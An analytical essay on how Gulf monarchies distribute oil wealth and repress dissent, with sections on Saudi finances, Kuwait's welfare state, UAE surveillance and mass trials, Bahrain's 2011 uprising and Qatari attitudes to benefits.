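Mohammed bin Salman also gained control of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's main sovereign wealth fund. It had belonged to the finance ministry since 1971 and had mostly lent money to Saudi companies. In 2015 the king moved it to the new economic council chaired by Mohammed, his son, who also became the fund's chairman. By the end of 2024 it managed about $913 billion.

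The fund can receive oil money without it first appearing in the budget. The fund gets cash and assets from the government, borrows, and reinvests its profits. The fund and its companies have acquired 16 per cent of Aramco through several transfers since 2022. Aramco expected to pay about $85 billion in dividends in 2025, so a stake of that size would bring in around $14 billion (SR51 billion), about half of what the government spent on social benefits.

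In some ways the fund has replaced the off-budget programmes of 1996. It lets a ruler spend oil money outside the ordinary budget, although one prince is now in charge instead of five or six. But the fund publishes accounts and sells bonds to foreign investors, so outsiders know far more about its finances than the embassy knew about the mosque project.

It is still unclear how to count the fund when working out who receives the rent. It invests most of its money inside the kingdom, including in new cities and tourist resorts. If these ventures earn a good return, the fund is saving on citizens' behalf, but if they fail, citizens will have paid for projects they had no part in choosing. Middle East Online's *Saudi budget deficit widens as oil volatility tests spending drive* reported that the authorities had delayed or scaled back some of the kingdom's large developments as the deficit grew.

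Kuwait's Future Generations Fund has a clearer purpose, which is to save for the time after oil. A 1976 law required the government to set aside 10 per cent of its revenue each year, and the fund invests abroad. Kuwait drew heavily on its foreign investments during and after the Iraqi occupation. The annual requirement lasted more than forty years, until 2020, when the treasury was short of cash and current spending was at risk. The Assembly then stopped requiring the transfer in years without a surplus.

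The law also bars officials from publishing the fund's accounts. The Assembly used to receive reports on the fund behind closed doors, but no elected body has received them since the Assembly was suspended in 2024.

### Who gains from Kuwait's welfare state

Kuwait is a better place than Saudi Arabia to study how oil money reaches households because researchers have examined its welfare system in detail, though their conclusions seem to conflict. El-Katiri, Fattouh and Segal (2011), in *Anatomy of an oil-based welfare state*, found that oil had created a "relatively egalitarian economy" and that the most important fact about the wealth was that it had benefited citizens. Hertog (2020), in *Reforming wealth distribution in Kuwait*, found that the current system disproportionately benefits richer households.

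An energy subsidy can give richer households more money and still narrow the relative income gap. Suppose one household earns 1,000 dinars a month and gains 50 from cheap energy, while another earns 10,000 and gains 200 because it has a large villa and several cars. The richer household gets four times as much money, but the subsidy raises its income by 2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the poorer one, so the relative gap between them narrows slightly. Dividing the same 250 dinars equally would narrow it more.

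State jobs also distribute oil money unevenly. People who are waiting for a job or have never had one miss out, and they are often young or female. Because state jobs pay well, citizens have a reason to refuse private work, so employers hire foreigners. El-Katiri and colleagues viewed the system more favourably overall, but they also thought public employment and subsidised utilities caused substantial distortions.

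Hertog proposes an unconditional "resource dividend", an equal cash payment to every adult citizen that would replace some subsidies and discretionary benefits. It would waste less energy than subsidies do, and it would reach people without state jobs. It would also make any cut obvious, because every citizen would know the exact amount. A government that wants to be able to reduce benefits quietly therefore has reason to prefer the current system.

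### Money in tax havens

Budgets and welfare studies do not show any money that rulers have hidden abroad. In *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (2017), Jørgen Juel Andersen, Niels Johannesen and colleagues looked for it in data on bank deposits in tax havens. They tested whether deposits from oil-producing countries grew after those countries' oil income rose for reasons outside their control. They estimated that about 15 per cent of such windfalls in autocracies ended up in secret accounts, and found no comparable effect in countries with strong checks on government.

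This is strong evidence that political institutions affect how much oil money disappears, because it does not depend on leaks or gossip. But the 15 per cent is an average for extra income in many autocracies, so multiplying it by Saudi oil revenue would not give a Saudi figure. Some of the deposits may belong to businessmen who profited from the boom. Total hidden wealth could still be larger, because bank deposits do not include yachts, houses and shares.

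### Taxes, subsidy cuts and cash

Until recently, when Saudi governments ran short of money, they mostly cut spending where citizens would notice least. When oil income collapsed in the 1980s, spending on construction projects fell from $35 billion in 1981 to an average of $12 billion a year in the second half of the decade. This mainly hurt foreign contractors and their foreign workers, according to the Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *The Woeful State of Saudi Finances*. Aid to poorer Arab countries also fell sharply.

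Subsidies lasted longer. According to MERIP's *The Saudi Economy A Few Years Yet Until Doomsday* (1993), Saudi officials told the International Monetary Fund that "political and social considerations" ruled out reducing them. Two years later the government began reducing them anyway and introduced charges for some public services, according to Euromoney's *Saudi Arabia*. By then, state employees' pay had also been frozen for years.

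Mohammed bin Salman has asked more of citizens, though not always successfully. The government cut state employees' allowances in September 2016 and restored them seven months later. In January 2018 it introduced a 5 per cent value-added tax (VAT) and raised fuel prices. Within days the king granted state employees an extra SR1,000 a month. Poorer and middle-income families could also get cash through a new scheme, the Citizen's Account.

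These payments fit Eibl and Hertog's argument that rulers find benefits hard to withdraw. The argument fits 2020 less well, when the government tripled VAT to 15 per cent and ended the monthly allowance during the pandemic and an oil slump. Citizens gained no political power in return. This counts against a simple version of the idea that taxes lead to demands for representation, but it is weak evidence because the government jails its critics.

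Taxes supplied 35 per cent of the Saudi treasury's revenue in 2025 and came to about 8 per cent of GDP, well above the regional figure of under 5 per cent that Daoud gives. Oil's share of revenue had fallen to 55 per cent, according to Okaz. Saudi Arabia still meets Beblawi's test for a rentier state, which is that rent must predominate, though less clearly than in the 1980s.

These shares make the state look less dependent on oil than it is. Suppose the government pays a clerk SR10,000 from oil revenue and he spends all of it on goods that carry VAT. About SR1,300 returns to the treasury as tax. The treasury records this as non-oil revenue, although the money came from oil. For the clerk, the tax works like a 13 per cent pay cut. VAT brings in new money when the person paying it earns a living from something other than state spending. It also collects money from foreigners, who receive few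 of the benefits.

### The war year

In 2026 the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil normally reaches the sea. Saudi oil production averaged 7.9 million barrels a day in the first nine months, down from 9.3 million a year earlier, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). But the average oil price rose to $88.7 a barrel from $69.9 over the same period. Multiplying price by production gives a daily value of about $700 million, up from $650 million in 2025. Export income depends on how much oil the kingdom used at home, but the government expected its total revenue for the year to be 7 per cent higher than in 2025.

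The government nonetheless expected to overspend its 2026 budget by SR123 billion, or 9.4 per cent. MEED attributes this to food stockpiles, support for public service companies and accelerated military plans. The latest estimates exceed the approved budget by SR76 billion for goods and services, SR20 billion for capital projects, SR18 billion for subsidies and SR11 billion for social benefits. State pay is SR9 billion under budget.

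The war probably does not explain all of this, because the government also overspent by 8 per cent in 2025 without such an emergency. The expected deficit for 2026, SR245 billion, was smaller than the one the year before. Some of the support for households was new, though. Argaam's *Saudi budget Q1 2026* shows subsidies at SR17.5 billion in the first quarter, 170 per cent more than a year earlier, and the companies that received them may have used the money to keep prices down. State employees as a group did less well, because the total pay bill hardly grew in 2026 while the government expected prices to rise by 1.8 per cent.

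The Saudi experience is a poor guide to the rest of the Gulf. Saudi Arabia has a pipeline to the Red Sea, the UAE has one to a port outside the Strait of Hormuz, and Oman's main oil terminal lies on the open ocean. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain normally ship their oil or gas through the strait, so high prices help them little when it is closed. In a long closure, their governments would have to draw on savings or borrow to keep paying benefits. Kuwait and Qatar have enormous sovereign wealth funds for this purpose, but Bahrain was already heavily in debt before the war.

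Saudi Arabia's war costs are likely to outlast the high oil prices. Martin (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead* that the government is willing to keep borrowing for defence and for trade routes that avoid Hormuz, and that its debt could pass its ceiling of 40 per cent of GDP before 2030. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) reports that fighting with Yemen's Houthis had also intensified by November 2026, with missiles and drones hitting targets inside the kingdom.

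The 2027 budget shifts money away from some services that citizens use. Military spending will rise by 3 per cent to SR263 billion, overtaking spending on health and social development, which will fall by 16 per cent to SR256 billion. Education spending will fall by 5 per cent, and the government plans to cut utility subsidies. It may not carry out the whole plan. In 2025 it budgeted SR260 billion for health and social development but spent SR279 billion.

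## United Arab Emirates: surveillance alongside welfare

The UAE produces about a third as much oil as Saudi Arabia and has less than a tenth as many citizens, so its rulers can afford to spend far more on each citizen. They do spend heavily, but they also watch their critics closely, and their courts have sentenced dozens of people to life in prison. The rulers would have little reason to do this if money were enough to keep people quiet.

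### Benefits, and half a council

Emiratis get free schooling and health care and can apply for housing grants or interest-free loans. A groom on a modest income can claim Dh70,000 (about $19,000) if he marries another Emirati. Abu Dhabi charges citizens about a quarter of what foreigners pay for electricity. In 2022 the federal government raised its annual support for poorer citizens from Dh2.75 billion to Dh5 billion. Citizens of Abu Dhabi, which owns most of the oil, generally do better than those of the five northern emirates, which have little oil.

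The seven hereditary rulers hold political power. They form the Supreme Council, which chooses the president from among its members and approves the prime minister. Citizens help elect only one national body, the 40-member Federal National Council. The rulers appointed all of its members until 2006 and still appoint 20.

The Federal National Council (FNC) can amend or reject a bill, but the president and the Supreme Council can override it, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Mass Convictions Following an Unfair Trial* (2013). The cabinet can also stop it from debating a subject on grounds of national interest. The council cannot introduce bills, as The National's *Activists seek direct and universal FNC elections* notes, or hold a vote of confidence. Kuwait's Assembly could block laws and remove ministers, so the two bodies have little in common beyond elections.

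Even for the other 20 seats, each ruler picks who can vote in his emirate, according to the UAE Embassy's *Federal National Council*. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* describes the rulers' selection process as unclear. The figures below come from the International Commission of Jurists, the UAE Government, International IDEA and The National's *Registration for Federal National Council candidates begins* (2023).

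| Election | People allowed to vote |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 6,689 |
| 2011 | 135,308 |
| 2019 | 337,738 |
| 2023 | 398,879 |

The electorate has thus grown about sixtyfold, while the council's powers have hardly changed. Political parties are illegal, so candidates stand as individuals.

### The petition of 2011

In February 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the president raised the minimum number of voters to 300 per seat, or 12,000 in all. More than 100 Emiratis responded in March with a petition for a council elected by all citizens, with the power to make laws and monitor the government. The signers included professors, former officials and former council members, according to Gulf News' *Online petition calls for universal suffrage in UAE*. Their petition was very mild by the standards of that spring, and in it they praised the rulers for preserving harmony between leaders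 and people.

The government became both more generous and more repressive. It promised about $1.6 billion for electricity and water in the northern emirates and raised military pensions by 70 per cent. By September it had expanded the electorate to more than ten times the new minimum size. But in April it arrested five activists, and it replaced the elected boards of the Jurists' Association and the Teachers' Association after both joined a call for reform.

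The five included Ahmed Mansoor, an engineer, and Nasser bin Ghaith, an economist. Prosecutors charged them with publicly insulting the president and other leaders. The attorney general also accused them of threatening state security and opposing the system of government, according to MEED's *Cautious political reform in the UAE*. On 27 November the Federal Supreme Court sentenced Mansoor to three years in prison and the others to two. The president freed them the next day, as Amnesty International's *'UAE Five' Pardoned by President* (2011) records, but their convictions stayed on file and Mansoor never got his passport back.

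### Two trials of many of the same people

The government then cracked down on al-Islah, an Islamist association that had operated legally since 1974. In December 2011 it revoked the citizenship of six people on security grounds, and in March 2012 it began a wave of arrests. The 94 people who went on trial in 2013 included judges, prosecutors, lawyers and several signatories of the petition. Prosecutors accused them of setting up an organisation that opposed the basic principles of the ruling system and had links to groups with "foreign agendas".

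On 2 July the court convicted 69 defendants and acquitted 25. Of those convicted, 56 received ten years, five received seven years, and eight who were abroad or in hiding received fifteen years. The law allowed no appeal.

Officials portrayed al-Islah as a branch of the Muslim Brotherhood that was plotting to seize power. The association shared much of the Brotherhood's outlook, but outsiders cannot check whether there was a plot. The judgment did not set out the evidence against each person, and officials kept out observers from the International Commission of Jurists. Seventy-one defendants complained of torture or other ill-treatment. The commission found that the court admitted disputed confessions without ordering an investigation, which is a serious failing whether or not the complaints were true. The authorities did not answer the commission's requests for meetings, so its account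 relies largely on defence lawyers and relatives.

Most of the ten-year sentences were due to end in 2022 or 2023. In December 2023, while the UAE was hosting the UN climate conference, prosecutors brought a new case over the "Justice and Dignity Committee". The government calls the committee a terrorist organisation, whereas Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2025) describes it as an independent advocacy group formed in 2010. At least 60 of the defendants had already been convicted in the first mass trial.

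In July 2024 the Abu Dhabi Federal Appeals Court sentenced 43 people to life for creating or running the committee. Five more received fifteen years for supporting al-Islah in articles and posts, and another five received ten years for money laundering, according to the state news agency WAM's *Abu Dhabi Federal Appeals Court convicts defendants* (2024). The court dismissed the cases against 24 others. In March 2025 the Federal Supreme Court rejected all 53 appeals after a single hearing, and in June it sentenced those 24 to life as well, bringing the number of life sentences to 67. The official count of 83 convicted "individuals" seems to include six companies, since the 53 and the 24 add up to 77 people.

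The government denies that it tried anyone twice for the same crime. According to WAM's *Federal Supreme Court* (2025), the 2013 judgment covered only the founding and running of al-Islah, while the 24 defendants faced separate charges of financing and collaboration under a 2004 counterterrorism law. The appeals court also said that the defendants had lawyers and could question witnesses in public.

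That distinction may be legally sound, but prosecutors could have used the 2004 law in the first trial. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2024) reports that the Emirates Detainees Advocacy Center, a prisoners' support group, found that prosecutors offered no new evidence in the second. WAM accuses the defendants of trying to reproduce the violent unrest seen in other Arab states, but it does not identify any violence they committed in the UAE. Given the timing, the government probably brought the second case largely to keep the prisoners in jail.

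### Ahmed Mansoor

Before 2011, Mansoor could campaign, sometimes successfully. In 2009 he led a petition against a restrictive media law, and the president suspended the law. After his release, he became one of the last people inside the country who would talk openly about political prisoners. Police took him from his home in March 2017.

The authorities have kept Ahmed Mansoor's charge sheet secret. Human Rights Watch's *The Persecution of Ahmed Mansoor*, written with the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, relies on a source with direct knowledge of the case. According to that source, prosecutors treated his posts about torture and secret prisons as false information. They used his Skype talks and his messages to human rights groups, including deleted emails going back to 2011, as evidence that he had harmed the state's reputation. The court acquitted him of cooperating with a terrorist organisation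 and convicted him on the other five charges.

In May 2018 a court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison, a fine of Dh1 million and three years of surveillance after his release, as Dajani reported in *Emirati Ahmed Mansoor fails to overturn 10-year jail term*. Judges at his trial and appeal ordered the authorities to respect his rights as a prisoner, but he remained in solitary confinement. Evidently the state security agency, which reports to the president, could ignore the judges' orders.

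The Foreign Ministry had called UN criticism of the academic's detention "totally incorrect" and said he was free to hire a lawyer and receive family visits, according to the Associated Press' *Emirati academic gets 10 years in prison over tweets* (2017). Human Rights Watch's source says he had no lawyer and only two half-hour visits in the first year. The UAE refuses outsiders access to him, so they cannot verify either account.

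Mansoor was sentenced to another fifteen years in the second mass trial. In November 2026 he was still in prison, reportedly in isolation, serving terms totalling 25 years, according to PEN International's *Take Action for Ahmed Mansoor*. If he serves the terms consecutively, he will be in his early seventies when he is released.

Lebanon sent the Egyptian-Turkish poet Abdulrahman al-Qaradawi to the UAE in January 2025 over a video criticising Arab governments. A court in Abu Dhabi convicted him in August 2026, and the president pardoned him within weeks, as Ata reported in *UAE President pardons Abdul Rahman Yusuf Al Qaradawi*. The pardon did not change the law under which other critics could be imprisoned.

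### Phones, calls and cameras

In August 2016 Mansoor received a text message with a link to "new secrets" about torture in Emirati jails. He sent it to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab's *The Million Dollar Dissident* (2016) showed that opening the link would have infected his iPhone with spyware from NSO Group, an Israeli company, through a chain of flaws unknown to Apple. Apple released an update to fix the flaws.

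That evidence shows what the link did but does not directly identify the sender, though NSO said it sold only to governments, and few governments besides Mansoor's own had much interest in him. Later disclosures made Emirati involvement more plausible. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had worked on a UAE hacking programme, Project Raven, whose targets included Mansoor. In 2021 three of the Americans agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges over their hacking work for an Emirati company that served the government. A minister, Anwar Gargash, had acknowledged that the UAE had a "cyber capability" but denied that it targeted Americans or friendly countries, a denial that did not cover Emiratis.

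The case against ToTok, a free messaging app, is less complete. The app spread quickly in 2019, helped by the UAE's restrictions on internet calls through WhatsApp and Skype. That December The New York Times, citing American officials and its own investigation, reported that Emirati intelligence used ToTok to follow people's conversations and movements. Apple and Google removed it from their stores. ToTok denied spying, and the telecoms regulator said that Emirati law prohibits unlawful interception. A security researcher who examined the app for the newspaper found no hidden malware. The app asked for access to contacts, location and the microphone, as many messaging apps do, and users agreed. It remains unclear who received the data, and the best evidence on that is classified.

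Abu Dhabi operates its camera network, Falcon Eye, openly. In 2016 the authorities announced that it linked thousands of cameras across the city and said it was for managing traffic and preventing crime. It presumably does both, but there is no good public evidence of how often state security uses it to follow critics.

The same uncertainty applies to AI. In 2025 the government announced that AI would help draft and review laws and that an AI system would advise the cabinet from January 2026. In July 2026 the United States made it easier for Emirati AI companies to buy advanced American chips, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*. None of this proves that the security services use AI against dissidents, but they would have an obvious use for it, since searching years of messages and camera footage by hand takes a lot of staff.

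Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: United Arab Emirates* (2026) concludes that surveillance has produced widespread self-censorship. If so, the state can discourage criticism without monitoring everyone, because people who don't know whether they are being monitored have to assume they might be.

### Saudi Arabia did much the same

Saudi Arabia obtained information about its critics from inside Twitter. In 2019, American prosecutors charged two former employees with acting as Saudi agents. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, allegedly looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. He left for Saudi Arabia before he was charged and has not stood trial. A US jury convicted the other, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022, so it is well established that Saudi Arabia recruited at least one insider.

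Saudi Arabia has also hacked critics abroad. In January 2026 London's High Court ruled for Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in Britain who had accused the kingdom of infecting his phones with NSO's Pegasus spyware and ordering an attack on him. The court awarded him £3 million, according to the Human Rights Defenders blog.

Saudi sentences for social media posts can be even harsher than Emirati ones, and are far less predictable. In 2022 an appeal court raised the sentence of Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at Leeds, from six years to 34. Later rulings cut it, and she left prison in 2025. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with few followers, to death, which another court replaced with 30 years in prison. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told Fox News that he was ashamed of the death sentence and blamed bad laws, although he runs the government.

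### Why jail people you can afford to please?

Exclusion from benefits may explain some of the repression in the UAE, but not all of it. One of the five activists arrested in 2011 was stateless, and foreigners, who get few of the benefits, also face arrest. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026) reports the arbitrary detention of at least five Shia foreign residents since the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February. But the defendants in the first mass trial included judges, professors and a member of the ruling family of Ras al-Khaimah, who had done well under the system, and the petition did not ask for money. These people may have wanted a vote, which welfare cannot provide, but an explanation that broad would cover almost any political prisoner anywhere.

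Another possibility is that oil pays for both welfare and repression. Oil income makes expensive spyware easier to buy, but jailing critics costs little. The 69 people convicted in 2013 were about one in 16,000 citizens. This assumes roughly 1.1 million citizens, since the 2011 electorate was about 12 per cent of Emiratis. Repression also continued when oil income fell. Oil dropped from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016, and the government ended petrol subsidies in 2015, but it still arrested Mansoor in 2017. This is limited evidence, because the government's large savings let it spend through a slump. Eibl and Hertog found that repression increased after threats in countries with and without oil, which is better evidence that it does not require rent.

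The idea that rulers fear organisation more than discontent explains more of what happened. Emiratis already had generous benefits before 2011, and the government had tolerated al-Islah for decades. It cracked down after uprisings had toppled rulers elsewhere and Emiratis from different political camps had signed the same petition. It also removed the boards of two professional associations that had only asked for reform, and it still bans trade unions. In the second mass trial, the court gave life sentences for running a committee and fifteen years for promoting al-Islah in writing. This fits well with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that rulers withhold the freedoms people need to organise.

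Fear of organisation explains the mass trials better than it explains Mansoor's ten-year sentence for posts and emails. By 2017 he was almost alone, and the court acquitted him of the one charge that involved cooperating with a terrorist organisation. The government may have feared him as a link between prisoners' families and the outside world, or it may have wanted to punish an embarrassing critic.

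It also helps explain why the rulers watch people who seem content. Benefits can make a citizen less likely to join an opposition movement, but they do not help the government find out whether one is forming. Kuwait's rulers could learn a good deal about opposition from an elected parliament, before they suspended it and prosecuted former members. The UAE's rulers choose who can vote for their parliament, and people who are afraid to speak will not tell them much, so the rulers have more reason to read private messages.

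## Bahrain: unequal benefits and the 2011 uprising

In early 2011, a large share of Bahrain's citizens joined street protests, while about a hundred Emiratis signed a petition. Bahrain's government regained control only after Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent forces. Bahrain is a good place to test whether benefits lead citizens to accept their government, because the state gave some citizens much more than others and a political scientist had surveyed both groups two years before the uprising.

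### Who got the jobs and the land

Bahrain earns much less oil money per citizen than its richest neighbours. The ruling Al Khalifa family, who are Sunni, conquered the islands in 1783 with allied tribes. Most citizens are Shia. Shia made up 53 per cent in the last official count, in 1941, and later estimates run from 60 to 75 per cent. *Ethnic Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (Gengler, 2011) reports slightly under 58 per cent in a 2009 survey. Gengler thinks the share is lower than most people assume because the government has naturalised foreign Sunnis who serve in the police and army.

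The clearest inequality was in security jobs. In the survey, 13 per cent of Sunni households had a member in the police or military, but none of the 117 employed Shia men said he worked for either. Some Shia men may have hidden such jobs from interviewers, but probably too few to explain a gap that large. Sunnis were also nearly 40 per cent more likely than comparable Shia to work for the state, and those who did tended to hold higher positions.

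The royal family owned a disproportionate share of land in a very small country and gave large plots to senior allies, according to MERIP's *Bahrain's Sunni Awakening* (2012), also by Gengler. The king and the prime minister each owned an island. Many Sunnis, like many Shia, could not afford private housing, and both groups resented the land grants. But Shia reportedly could not own property in al-Rifa, a town where many of the rulers' tribal allies lived.

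### February and March 2011

The protests began on 14 February 2011, nine years after King Hamad imposed a new constitution. According to Clarke (2025), in *The New Rentierism in the Middle East*, protesters occupied the Pearl Roundabout in Manama, the capital, and said they would stay until the king agreed to elections and a constitutional monarchy. Gengler describes crowds calling for the ruling family to go. The demands probably changed over time, since an official inquiry found that they escalated after security forces killed demonstrators.

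Estimates of the protests' size also vary, from thousands of people (Human Rights Watch) to hundreds of thousands (Gengler). Bahrain had about 530,000 citizens in 2007, so Gengler's figure implies that more than a third of them took part, which seems high for any one day. Even 100,000 protesters would have been nearly one in five citizens.

Some Sunnis joined the protests, where people wore badges reading "No Sunni, No Shi'i, Just Bahraini". The government treated this as especially dangerous. Police harassed people wearing the badges, and a military court sentenced Ibrahim Sharif, the Sunni leader of a secular party, to five years in prison. Many more Sunnis attended large pro-government rallies.

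For almost a month the authorities let demonstrations proceed and released some prisoners, according to Index on Censorship's *International Mission to Bahrain Report* (2012). The crown prince negotiated with al-Wifaq, the largest opposition group, but the talks failed. Around 10 March the other Gulf monarchies announced a $20 billion fund to help Bahrain and Oman counter dissent. If half of it was for Bahrain, that came to nearly $20,000 per citizen, but the protests continued.

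By then protesters had blocked major roads, and Sunnis and Shia were fighting in several areas. On 14 March about 1,000 Saudi military personnel and 500 Emirati police began arriving, and the king declared a state of emergency the next day. PBS's *Independent Commission Bahrain Tortured Activists in Deadly Crackdown* recounts that Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout and tore down the monument at its centre.

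### What the inquiry found

Under foreign pressure, the king appointed five international experts to investigate. They gathered about 9,000 testimonies, according to Amnesty International UK's *Bahrain critical report should become human rights turning point*, and reported in November 2011. Because the king chose the experts, their conclusions, which Jadaliyya (2011) published, are hard to dismiss as opposition propaganda.

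The commission linked 35 deaths to the unrest. It attributed 19 of the 30 civilian deaths to the security forces and two to other civilians, but could not determine who was responsible for the other nine. The other five dead were members of the security forces, and demonstrators killed three of them. The government arrested 2,929 people under the emergency decree and released 2,178 without charge. The commission received 559 complaints of mistreatment in custody, all but nine of them from Shia, and concluded that torture had been a deliberate practice, sometimes used to extract confessions.

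The government also used dismissal as a punishment. Employers fired 2,075 public-sector and 2,464 private-sector workers for supporting or joining strikes that the commission thought were probably legal. Most of the public employees later got their jobs back. Having a state job to lose had not stopped them from supporting or joining the strikes.

Officials blamed Iran, but the commission found no discernible link between Iran and specific incidents. It could not check the government's intelligence claims, so it did not rule out Iranian involvement. It also found that some demonstrators had attacked Sunnis and South Asian workers, and that mobs had killed four foreigners.

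### The elected chamber

In 2010, al-Wifaq won 18 of the 40 seats in Bahrain's elected chamber. The districts it won had 9,533 voters on average, compared with 6,196 in the others, so they contained more than half the electorate but elected fewer than half the members. The smallest district had 770 voters and the largest 16,223.

The chamber did little to restrain the government even when al-Wifaq held seats. Gengler wrote in early 2012 that the two Sunni Islamist groups in it had merely approved government initiatives and obstructed the opposition. The inquiry did not lead to broader power-sharing either. The title of the Bahrain Center for Human Rights' *Cosmetic Reforms* (2023) reflects the group's view of the decade of reform that followed.

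### Did better-off Bahrainis object less?

If benefits buy acceptance, citizens who are doing well should be happier with the government than those who are struggling. Gengler tested this with the first mass political survey of Bahrain. He drew a random sample of 500 households from the government's population database, and his team interviewed people in 435 of them between January and June 2009.

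Bahrainis' ratings of their government depended far more on sect than on household finances. On a scale of 1 to 10, about 90 per cent of Sunnis rated its performance at least 5, while 82 per cent of Shia rated it below 5. In Gengler's model, being Sunni rather than Shia raised the rating by about four points. Each step down a four-step scale of household finances lowered a Shia respondent's rating by about half a point but made no clear difference to a Sunni's.

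Gengler ran similar tests on six political opinions. Household finances helped predict four of them among Shia and two among Sunnis. Shia opinions therefore depended to some extent on economic satisfaction, and his MERIP article overstates the result when it says that they do not. Better-off Shia were still much more critical than badly-off Sunnis.

The pattern for protest was different. Gengler estimated that a Shia with very good household finances had a 48 per cent chance of having demonstrated in the previous three years, almost the same as the 51 per cent for one with very bad finances. Among Sunnis, the chance rose from 7 per cent for those with very good finances to 45 per cent for those with very bad finances. Prosperity thus seems to have discouraged protest only among citizens who already tended to support the government.

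The result for Sunnis is less reliable than it appears. Only seven people in the whole survey described their finances as very bad, so the 45 per cent is largely an extrapolation. The question also did not cover what the demonstration was about, and some Sunnis may have been marching against the Shia opposition.

The interviews also had problems. About a third of the people the team approached refused or did not respond, and women made up only 29 per cent of the Shia respondents. Shia rated the government 1.7 points higher when the interviewer was Sunni, which suggests that people were hiding their views. Such concealment would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they were, so it does not explain the gap between them.

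A more basic limitation is that the survey measured how well off people felt, not what the state had given them. A Shia shopkeeper may be comfortable yet know that the police would never hire his son. The survey shows that prosperity did not reconcile people like him to the government, but not whether equal treatment would have.

### Spending that creates opponents

In *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, Okruhlik (1999) argued that the way a government spends oil money can produce the opposition the spending is meant to prevent. Unequal spending gives people a grievance, and some of the money gives them the means to organise.

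Her examples come from Saudi Arabia. The government moved banks and embassies from the Hejaz, the old commercial region in the west, to Riyadh, which strengthened the Hejazi merchants' sense of a separate identity. It filled the bureaucracy with people from Najd, the ruling family's home region, and gave contracts to businessmen from the same families. When oil income fell in the 1980s, officials and businessmen together opposed the government's attempt to restructure the economy. The government also kept funding Islamic universities while cutting other programmes, and these universities provided the early Islamist opposition with its intellectuals, computers and fax machines.

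Other regions got too little. The Shia of the Eastern Province worked in the oil industry but had few schools and hospitals. They rioted in 1979 and 1980, and the development money came afterwards. The south-west also waited a long time for its share, and many people there felt as close to Yemen as to the Saudi state.

Okruhlik's argument is hard to disprove because, on her account, both giving money and withholding it can create opponents. It is most convincing where she traces how this happens, as she does with the universities. Similarly, excluding Shia from Bahrain's security forces helped keep those forces loyal but gave most citizens a reason to see them as someone else's army.

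Favoured citizens can also cause trouble for the government. A government with limited money may spend it on winning over critics, and some Sunni members of parliament complained to Gengler that new housing was going to Shia villages. After the uprising, thousands of Sunnis attended weekly rallies of a youth movement that wanted a larger share of benefits and more say in decisions. The government had told them that the Shia opposition was a mortal threat, so they saw any compromise with the opposition as a betrayal.

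### Which benefits would citizens give up?

Qatar has far more gas revenue per citizen than Bahrain and much less political conflict, so it offers better conditions for studying what citizens want from a rentier state. In *Refinancing the Rentier State*, Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019) asked Qataris to rate their benefits one at a time. Respondents rated nearly all of them as essential, so the researchers also made them choose between benefits.

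In early 2016, researchers surveyed 812 Qatari citizens by telephone. They asked each person to imagine that the state had to cut spending and to choose which of two baskets of benefits to keep. Each basket held two benefits picked at random, so a person might choose between free electricity with a government job and free health care with no taxes. Each person chose three times. The table shows how much including each benefit changed the chance that people would choose a basket.

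| Benefit | Change in chance of being kept (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Free education | +13 |
| Free health care | +9 |
| Free water and electricity | +8 |
| Government job opportunities | +4 |
| Land allotment | 0 |
| Social allowance | −6 |
| No taxes | −9 |
| Marriage allowance | −18 |

Qataris favoured services that everyone receives over benefits that depend on eligibility or connections, even when those benefits could be worth much more. A free plot of land, for example, is extremely valuable, but a citizen may have to appeal to the royal court to get one. In a parallel experiment on state spending, people again put education and health first and involvement in foreign crises last by a wide margin.

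The low value they placed on having no taxes fits poorly with the theory that citizens stay politically quiet in return for not being taxed. In a second survey in 2017, the researchers asked 788 Qataris how the state should close its deficit. A new tax on goods and services was the most popular answer, at 30 per cent, and only 7 per cent chose lower pay for state employees. But 27 per cent rejected every option, even though this was not one of the answers offered. Among people aged 27 to 50, those with lower incomes were more likely to reject them all.

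Gengler and colleagues conclude that public services do more than private favours to uphold the bargain between rulers and citizens. The resistance to pay cuts suggests that this conclusion is slightly overstated, since people may care more about the salary they already have than about "job opportunities" in general. The surveys also measure preferences rather than loyalty. A citizen who would rather lose the marriage allowance than free schooling might accept losing either without turning against the emir.

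### Help from richer neighbours

Bahrain's rulers survived although their spending had failed to win over most citizens. Clarke argues that since 2011 oil has protected Middle Eastern autocracies mainly through foreign intervention. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have used their wealth to send money, weapons and sometimes troops to governments and factions they favour. Saudi and Emirati rulers feared that a successful democracy nearby would encourage their own citizens to demand one, and that elections would bring Islamists to power. In Bahrain they also saw a Shia movement threatening a fellow Sunni monarchy.

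As in Oman and Equatorial Guinea, foreign backing could replace some support at home. A ruler whose neighbours will send police and money can leave more of his citizens dissatisfied. Unlike Oman's British patrons, Bahrain's neighbours mainly wanted the protests to end.

The United States was another, less consistent patron. It has kept its Gulf naval headquarters in Bahrain for decades and signed a defence pact with the country in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Bahrain* (2013) records that Washington paused a sale of armoured vehicles and anti-tank weapons after criticism of the crackdown, but resumed other arms sales in May 2012.

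Clarke thinks the Gulf intervention was probably decisive in Bahrain. The timing supports this, because Bahraini forces had failed to clear the roundabout for good before the reinforcements came. But Bahraini forces did the final clearing themselves, and the government might have managed without help because it had the support of the army and most Sunnis.

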